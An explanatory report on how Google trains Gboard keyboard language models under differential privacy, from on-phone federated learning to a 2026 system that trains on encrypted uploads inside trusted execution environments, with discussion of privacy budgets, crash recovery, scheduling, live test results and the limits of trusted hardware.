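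By February 2024 Google had more than 30 Gboard language models trained with differential privacy in at least 15 countries, with ε ranging from 0.994 to 13.69. Xu and Zhang report that the two with the strongest privacy guarantees, for Brazilian Portuguese and Latin American Spanish, were the first with ε below 1. Training the Brazilian model used more than 12,000 phones per round, and each phone could take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. It also used a newer version of DP-FTRL with a different pattern of noise. For the model in Spain, switching to that version lowered ε from 5.37 to 3.42 without using more phones per round. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025 Google had replaced all the older Gboard language models trained on user data without differential privacy.

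### Pretraining on public and synthetic text

Every round of training on phones adds to the privacy loss, so it helps to start with a model already trained on other text. Xu and colleagues first trained each model on C4, a large collection of text from public web pages. For British English, this pretraining saved about 1,000 rounds on phones. They used only half of C4 because further pretraining did not always improve the final model.

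Web pages are not written much like text messages. Wu, Xu and colleagues, with Ramage as last author, used a large language model to produce more suitable text in *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (2024). They used it to select web passages on topics that people might discuss on their phones, which reduced C4 from 782 to 136 gigabytes, and to rewrite some of them as conversations. They also used it to generate about 30 million chats from prompts that specified details such as the writer's age, the app, the time of day and the topic. The researchers wrote the prompts without looking at any Gboard user's text.

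The invented chats lacked variety and contained only 79.3% of the keyboard model's 30,000 words. Combining all three kinds of text worked best. Before any training on phones, accuracy on real typing in the United States rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, a relative gain of 22.8%. In India, it rose from 4.4% to 5.3%, a relative gain of 19.0%.

Training on phones then closed most of the gap. The new US model reached 17% accuracy in about 600 rounds instead of 1,100, but in live use the finished model increased typing speed by only 0.11%. Both models in that comparison trained for the same number of rounds and had the same privacy guarantee. With the better text, Google could instead stop training earlier and get a stronger guarantee for about the same quality.

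### Are the guarantees strong enough?

Gboard's weakest guarantee, ε = 13.69 for the model in Portugal, allows one person's data to make an outcome about 880,000 times as likely. In *How to DP-fy ML*, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) call an ε of up to 1 strong and up to 10 reasonable. Above 10, they say, the guarantee alone is not enough evidence that a model is anonymous. They acknowledge that there is no consensus on these limits, and that complex models still work acceptably at an ε of roughly 10. McMahan, Thakurta and Xu co-wrote the guide, so it isn't an independent standard for Gboard.

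The guide cites harsher criticism from Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2022), who describe guarantees with very large ε as "DP in the name only". They found that ordinary methods for preventing overfitting sometimes protected privacy about as well.

Ponomareva and colleagues reply that known attacks usually achieve much less than the formal limit allows. In one experiment, training a language model with an ε of 320 for single examples still made its training text 15 times harder to extract. This is good evidence of protection against that kind of attack, but someone may invent a better one. Ponomareva and colleagues also point out that the calculation assumes an attacker can see every intermediate model, when usually only the final one is released. That argument is weaker for Gboard, because its server sends intermediate models to thousands of phones in every round.

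Google also calculates the guarantee separately for each model, although Bun and Steinke prove that the ρ values add up when the same person's data is used in several models. In Spain, the 2022 next-word model had a ρ of 0.81. Two later versions had 0.35 and 0.52, and a model that ranks possible words during typing had 0.89. A phone that contributed as often as allowed to all four would have a total ρ of 2.57, which converts to an ε of about 18.

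Contributing that often is not unusual. The version with ρ = 0.35 needed 1,900 rounds of 6,500 phones, an average of nearly three contributions from each of Spain's estimated 4.21 million phones, and the maximum was three. McMahan and Thakurta noted that their model's 0.81 was better than the 2.63 used for the 2020 US Census, but the combined total is almost as high as the Census figure. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that each guarantee covers one training run and excludes the privacy loss from tuning settings and choosing the final version.

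### Public text and the trusted server

The guarantee also doesn't cover people whose writing is in the web text used for pretraining. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, object to calling such models private, because they can still memorize personal information that someone posted by mistake or for a different purpose. Wu and colleagues cite this criticism but treat it as a separate topic. Xu and Zhang later responded that Google applies several layers of protection, including tools that detect personal information. These tools reduce the risk but give the people who wrote the web text no formal guarantee.

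Tramèr and colleagues raise two other concerns that apply less to Gboard. They warn that researchers often test private training on data too similar to the public data, but Google tested its models on real typing. They also worry that the best pretrained models are too large to run on phones, which would force users to send private data elsewhere. Gboard's next-word models had a few million parameters and ran on the phone.

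All these guarantees depend on the server adding the noise correctly. Xu and colleagues say that users must trust the service provider to do this. Google published the core code, so outsiders can check the algorithm, but they could not confirm that the server was running that code.

Phones could add all the noise themselves, but the tests by Suliman and Leith showed how much that would harm the model. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which Google Research lists among Ramage's publications, describes in its abstract the same choice between adding excessive noise on each device and trusting the provider to be honest. Secure aggregation partly avoided this choice by hiding individual updates, but Google used it for only two of the models that Xu and colleagues describe, and it made training notably slower.

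## Moving training from phones to verifiable servers, 2024 to 2026

From 2017, federated learning in Gboard sent the model to phones and left the text on them. In September 2026, Daly and colleagues, with Ramage as last author, described a system in which phones instead encrypt their training examples and upload them, and Google trains the model on its own servers.

The training runs inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), server hardware that hides data from the machine's operator even while a program is using that data. The processor encrypts the program's memory and signs an attestation, a statement that identifies the software it has loaded. Google's system uses TEE technology from AMD and Intel. If the hardware works as promised, outsiders can now confirm that Google's server runs the code it published.

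### Redefining federated learning

A definition of federated learning that came out of a 2019 workshop at Google required each client's raw data to be "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred", which would have excluded this system. Ramage was one of the dozens of researchers who published that definition. In 2024 he, Daly and four other co-authors proposed a new one.

Their definition drops the requirement about location but still describes many clients solving a machine-learning problem under a service provider's coordination. Under the new definition, a complete system should let clients keep full control over their data, which programs may use it and how those programs anonymize the results. It should also give users appropriate transparency and control. The new wording follows the four privacy principles of 2021.

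The co-authors had practical reasons to redefine the term. Phones could train models of only about 10 to 20 million parameters, and synchronizing groups of phones caused constant operational trouble. The co-authors were also redefining the term to fit a server-based system they were building. Five of the six had already helped design it, and Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) had published the design that April in *Confidential Federated Computations*.

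Daly and colleagues' argument is still good, because keeping data on the phone never guaranteed its privacy. The 2018 next-word system met the old definition, yet Suliman and Leith later showed how to recover typed words from the updates its server received. A server that stores text it cannot decrypt may expose less. Daly and colleagues add that calling a system federated learning has never been enough to describe its privacy, and that designers need to explain how they meet each principle.

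However, anyone could understand the old definition's guarantee that your text does not leave your phone. In the new system it does leave, and the claim that Google cannot read it depends on processors, cryptography and published code that few people can assess. Other researchers still use the term in its old sense. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes federated learning as training a shared model without participants "sharing their raw data". Gboard's 2018 system would not fully meet the new definition, because phones could not control which programs the server ran.

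The new definition is the better standard for judging a system's privacy, but keeping the old name could mislead people who accepted federated learning because their messages stayed on the phone. They could easily assume their messages still stay there.

### From the phone to the trained model

Google first used this architecture for statistics. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) announced an early application. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) described a production version that could, for example, sort transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic. The 2026 system reuses that version's central parts and adds model training.

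The most important of these parts is the key management service, a cluster of TEEs that creates pairs of encryption keys. Phones use the public key to encrypt data. The private key, which decrypts it, stays in the memory of the TEEs, where Google should not be able to read it. Training then works as follows:

1. A phone that is charging and on Wi-Fi prepares its training examples. It downloads a public key and an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the data.
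2. The phone checks that the key came from the key service's software running in a genuine TEE. It also checks that this software and the access policy both appear in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can alter without leaving evidence.
3. The phone encrypts the examples, ties them to the policy and uploads them to ordinary storage. It has no further work to do.
4. Once enough uploads have arrived, Google starts the training program in a TEE. The key service compares the program with the policy attached to the data and provides the decryption keys only if they match.
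5. The program trains the model and releases versions that contain the noise required for differential privacy. It can share the work with other TEEs after checking their software too.

Phones reject any policy not in the log, so an outsider who watches the log can see every policy a phone might accept. Without the log, Google could send most phones a strict policy and a few chosen phones a lax one. An independent nonprofit runs the log, according to Eichner and colleagues.

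For model training, the access policy contains the full Python code of the training program and digital fingerprints of all the software it runs on. In the sample policy that Daly and colleagues published in 2026, the program stops with an error if its privacy loss, ρ, would exceed 0.58.

Google can keep some of the code secret, such as a proprietary step that processes each user's examples. Eichner and colleagues explain that secret code can change a person's data without weakening the privacy guarantee, because differential privacy limits that person's influence on the model whatever their data looks like. But the secret code must handle one user at a time, and the public code must clear the secret code's memory between users. Otherwise the secret code could copy one person's data into many people's results, and the noise would no longer be enough to hide it.

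The system does not add noise automatically, so whoever writes the training program is responsible for making sure everything it releases is anonymous. If Google approved a program that released too much, the evidence would be in a public log with Google's signature on it, but somebody would have to read the program to notice.

### Recovering from a crash in round 206

A training run that lasts for weeks has to survive crashes, and careless recovery could undo the privacy guarantee. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that trains for 1,000 rounds, releasing a noised model every 10 rounds and saving an encrypted record of its progress after every round. The program crashes in the middle of round 206.

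A replacement program may continue from the progress saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from anything earlier. If it went back to round 195, it would reach round 200 a second time and release that model again with fresh random noise. Anyone who had both versions could average them and cancel some of the noise. In the simplest case, averaging four versions halves the noise and averaging 100 cuts it to a tenth. An operator who could crash the program at will and restart it from an old save could therefore gradually remove the protection.

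To prevent this, the program can release a model only if the key service records the release and the matching saved progress in the same step. A replacement program must start from that point or later. Google could try to erase the record by restarting the key service, but Cheu and colleagues point out that this would also destroy the decryption keys, which are in the same database. The uploads would then be unreadable.

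### Twice as many phones

Daly and colleagues compared the old and new systems on a Japanese language model. Both training runs used 3,000 rounds of 6,500 contributions each.

The old system took 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point during that time, only 8.5 million contributed. The server never sent work to 20.5 million of the others, and 6.5 million received work but never finished it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

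Each run needed 19.5 million contributions (3,000 × 6,500). Each participating phone supplied an average of 2.3 of them in the old system, compared with 1.1 per upload in the new one. The new system therefore drew on about twice as many phones for the same amount of training and depended less on any one of them.

This also reduces but doesn't eliminate the bias toward phones that are often available. Phones still have to be charging and on Wi-Fi to upload. But preparing an upload takes much less work than training a model, so interruptions rarely stopped a phone from finishing. The vast majority of available phones that did not upload in time had no suitable data.

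Google could reach more phones by collecting for longer, but the decryption keys expire. If the keys last 30 days and collection takes six days, the program has 24 days left to train and release the model. It cannot use uploads that arrive after training starts.

### A better schedule

The new system also controls when it uses each phone's data. In the old system, the number of rounds between a phone's contributions depended on its 144-hour timer and on how quickly other phones responded. The new server has all the uploads before it starts, so it can use every upload once before reusing any.

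Google collected 11.8 million uploads for an English model, enough for about 1,815 rounds at 6,500 per round. Daly and colleagues report a minimum separation of 1,822 rounds, and the small difference comes from rounding the number of uploads. An upload used in round 1 can be used again in rounds 1,823 and 3,645. A fourth use would fall in round 5,467, but the calculation covers only 5,000 rounds, so the maximum is three. In the old system, a phone could contribute up to eight times in 5,000 rounds, with as few as 561 rounds between contributions.

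Fewer, more widely spaced contributions need less noise for the same privacy. For a ρ of 0.232 after 5,000 rounds, the new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the old one would have needed 9.54. With equal noise, the new system would instead give stronger privacy, with a ρ about 3.4 times smaller, because ρ falls with the square of the noise multiplier. Some of the gain comes from fitting the pattern of DP-FTRL's correlated noise to the longer gap between contributions, where the old system used a preset pattern.

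The figure of 9.54 is calculated, not taken from a real training run. The old model that Daly and colleagues used for comparison had a noise multiplier of 7.38, which implies a ρ of about 0.39 after 5,000 rounds. Its training ran for 8,616 rounds over 85 days.

Holding all the data on a server could eventually allow the random selection that was impossible with phones. Google cannot read the uploads, but it can see which ones the program opens, so it would first have to keep itself from learning which ones the program uses in each round. Daly and colleagues suggest shuffling the uploads in a way that outsiders can verify, or having the program open more uploads than it uses.

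### The live test

Google then tested an English model from the new system against the one Gboard was using, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The model helps with autocorrection, word completion and next-word prediction. Typing speed and the rate at which people changed Gboard's suggestions stayed about the same, but the other differences were large.

| | Model in use | Best model from the new system |
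|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| ε, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Most that one person's data can multiply an outcome's probability | about 4,100 | about 110 |
| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

Daly and colleagues report the ρ values, with the older one recalculated for the same noise method. The standard conversion gives the ε values:

$$0.641 + 2\sqrt{0.641 \times 23.03} \approx 8.3, \qquad 0.215 + 2\sqrt{0.215 \times 23.03} \approx 4.7 .$$

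Cutting ρ threefold cuts ε less than twofold, since most of ε comes from the square-root term. But ε is an exponent, so the limit on how much one person's data can change the odds fell by a factor of almost 40. An ε of 4.7 is not Gboard's lowest, since two models from the old system had an ε below 1. However, the new system gives a better guarantee for the same quality and finishes training sooner.

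These results probably don't show the best the system can do, because Daly and colleagues tried only one configuration per model. The system is also untested on models too large for phones, although escaping the limits of phones was a major reason for moving training to servers. The largest models trained this way so far have 10 million parameters, which phones could already handle. Much larger models may need graphics processors with TEE protection and faster communication between the machines.

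### Weaknesses of trusted hardware

Eichner and colleagues argue that their design divides trust between Google and the chip maker. Privacy fails only if the hardware has a flaw and someone at Google exploits it. This improves on the 2019 system without secure aggregation, in which Google's server could read each update. The design assumes, as Cheu and colleagues acknowledge, that the chip maker does not collude with Google.

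But if someone finds a flaw, users must again trust Google, and the risk is greater than before. The old server kept no individual updates. The new one stores encrypted training examples for days or weeks, so a broken TEE could expose what individual people typed.

Eichner and colleagues exclude attacks by someone with physical access to the machine, including attempts to read signals between the processor and its memory, because they say such attacks require great sophistication and have no known remedy. That may be reasonable for outside hackers, but it is less reassuring about the company that owns the data center, since it can open the machines whenever it likes.

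The design also doesn't protect against side channels, which are ways a program's behavior can leak information. The operator can observe how long a program runs, how large its encrypted messages are and which parts of memory it uses. On AMD's processors, the same value at the same location in memory always has the same encrypted form, so the operator can tell when the value changes. If such leaks revealed the random noise, someone could subtract it from the released model. Programs can disguise how they use memory, but this slows them down considerably.

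Eichner and colleagues left side channels for later work, and Cheu and colleagues said in 2025 that their system did not yet address them. In 2026, Daly and colleagues still listed them as a known limitation. To show the weaknesses of current TEEs, they cite a 2026 study of side channels on the type of machine they use. Albert Cheu and Adrià Gascón, who had worked on Google's design, co-wrote that study.

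Key expiry is a smaller weakness. A TEE has no trustworthy clock, so the key service relies on the time that Google's machines supply. The service never moves its clock backward, and phones don't upload if the time is clearly wrong. But Google could slow the clock after the uploads arrive and keep the data readable for longer than promised. The access policy would still limit which programs could use the data and how often.

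### Rollback and missing uploads

The design does better against the attacks that Wu and colleagues describe in *DIST-FL*. They show that a dishonest operator can misuse a TEE without reading its memory, by restoring an earlier state or by controlling which data reaches it. For example, the operator could combine a group's updates, roll the TEE back, and combine them again without one person's update. The difference between the two results would reveal that update.

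Google's key service blocks this because it keeps a record of what a program has already released and prevents the program from returning to an earlier state. Differential privacy also protects someone whose data the operator mixes with fake uploads, since the noise is large enough to hide one person's data even if all the other uploads are fake.

Neither protection guarantees that the operator includes every client's update. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, the server repeatedly left out clients with pictures of trucks, and the resulting model recognized trucks poorly. Google's published design does not appear to stop the company from discarding some phones' uploads. Discarding them would make the model worse for those users but would not expose their text. Wu and colleagues propose having several servers report which updates they received, so that no single server can drop updates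 undetected.

### Who checks the log?

Some critics object to sending private text to a server at all, even under a better access policy. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (September 2026), Portnoy and Klosowski, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, questioned whether TEEs solve the problem of AI features that process messages on company servers. They are less concerned about features that run entirely on the device. They write about messaging apps, but people type their encrypted messages on keyboards such as Gboard, and Google has moved its training toward servers.

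Even if one accepts TEEs in principle, the protection depends on someone inspecting the log and the programs it lists. No outsider appears to have published an audit of the federated learning system. Phones could require an independent auditor to approve a policy before they upload anything, but Eichner and colleagues wrote in a 2025 revision of their paper that Google's production system did not use this option.

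The closest published review, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), covers a different Google product, which runs AI models on servers for phone users. Google hired the reviewers' firm, NCC Group, for 100 person-days of work. They found that Google had strongly limited the risk of exposing people's data unless the whole organization decided to do so. They considered that power unavoidable in this system because Google builds the AI chips itself. The same conclusion does not automatically apply to the federated learning system, which uses other companies' processors. The review also offers little evidence about the security of those processors, because it excluded the platform based on AMD's TEEs.
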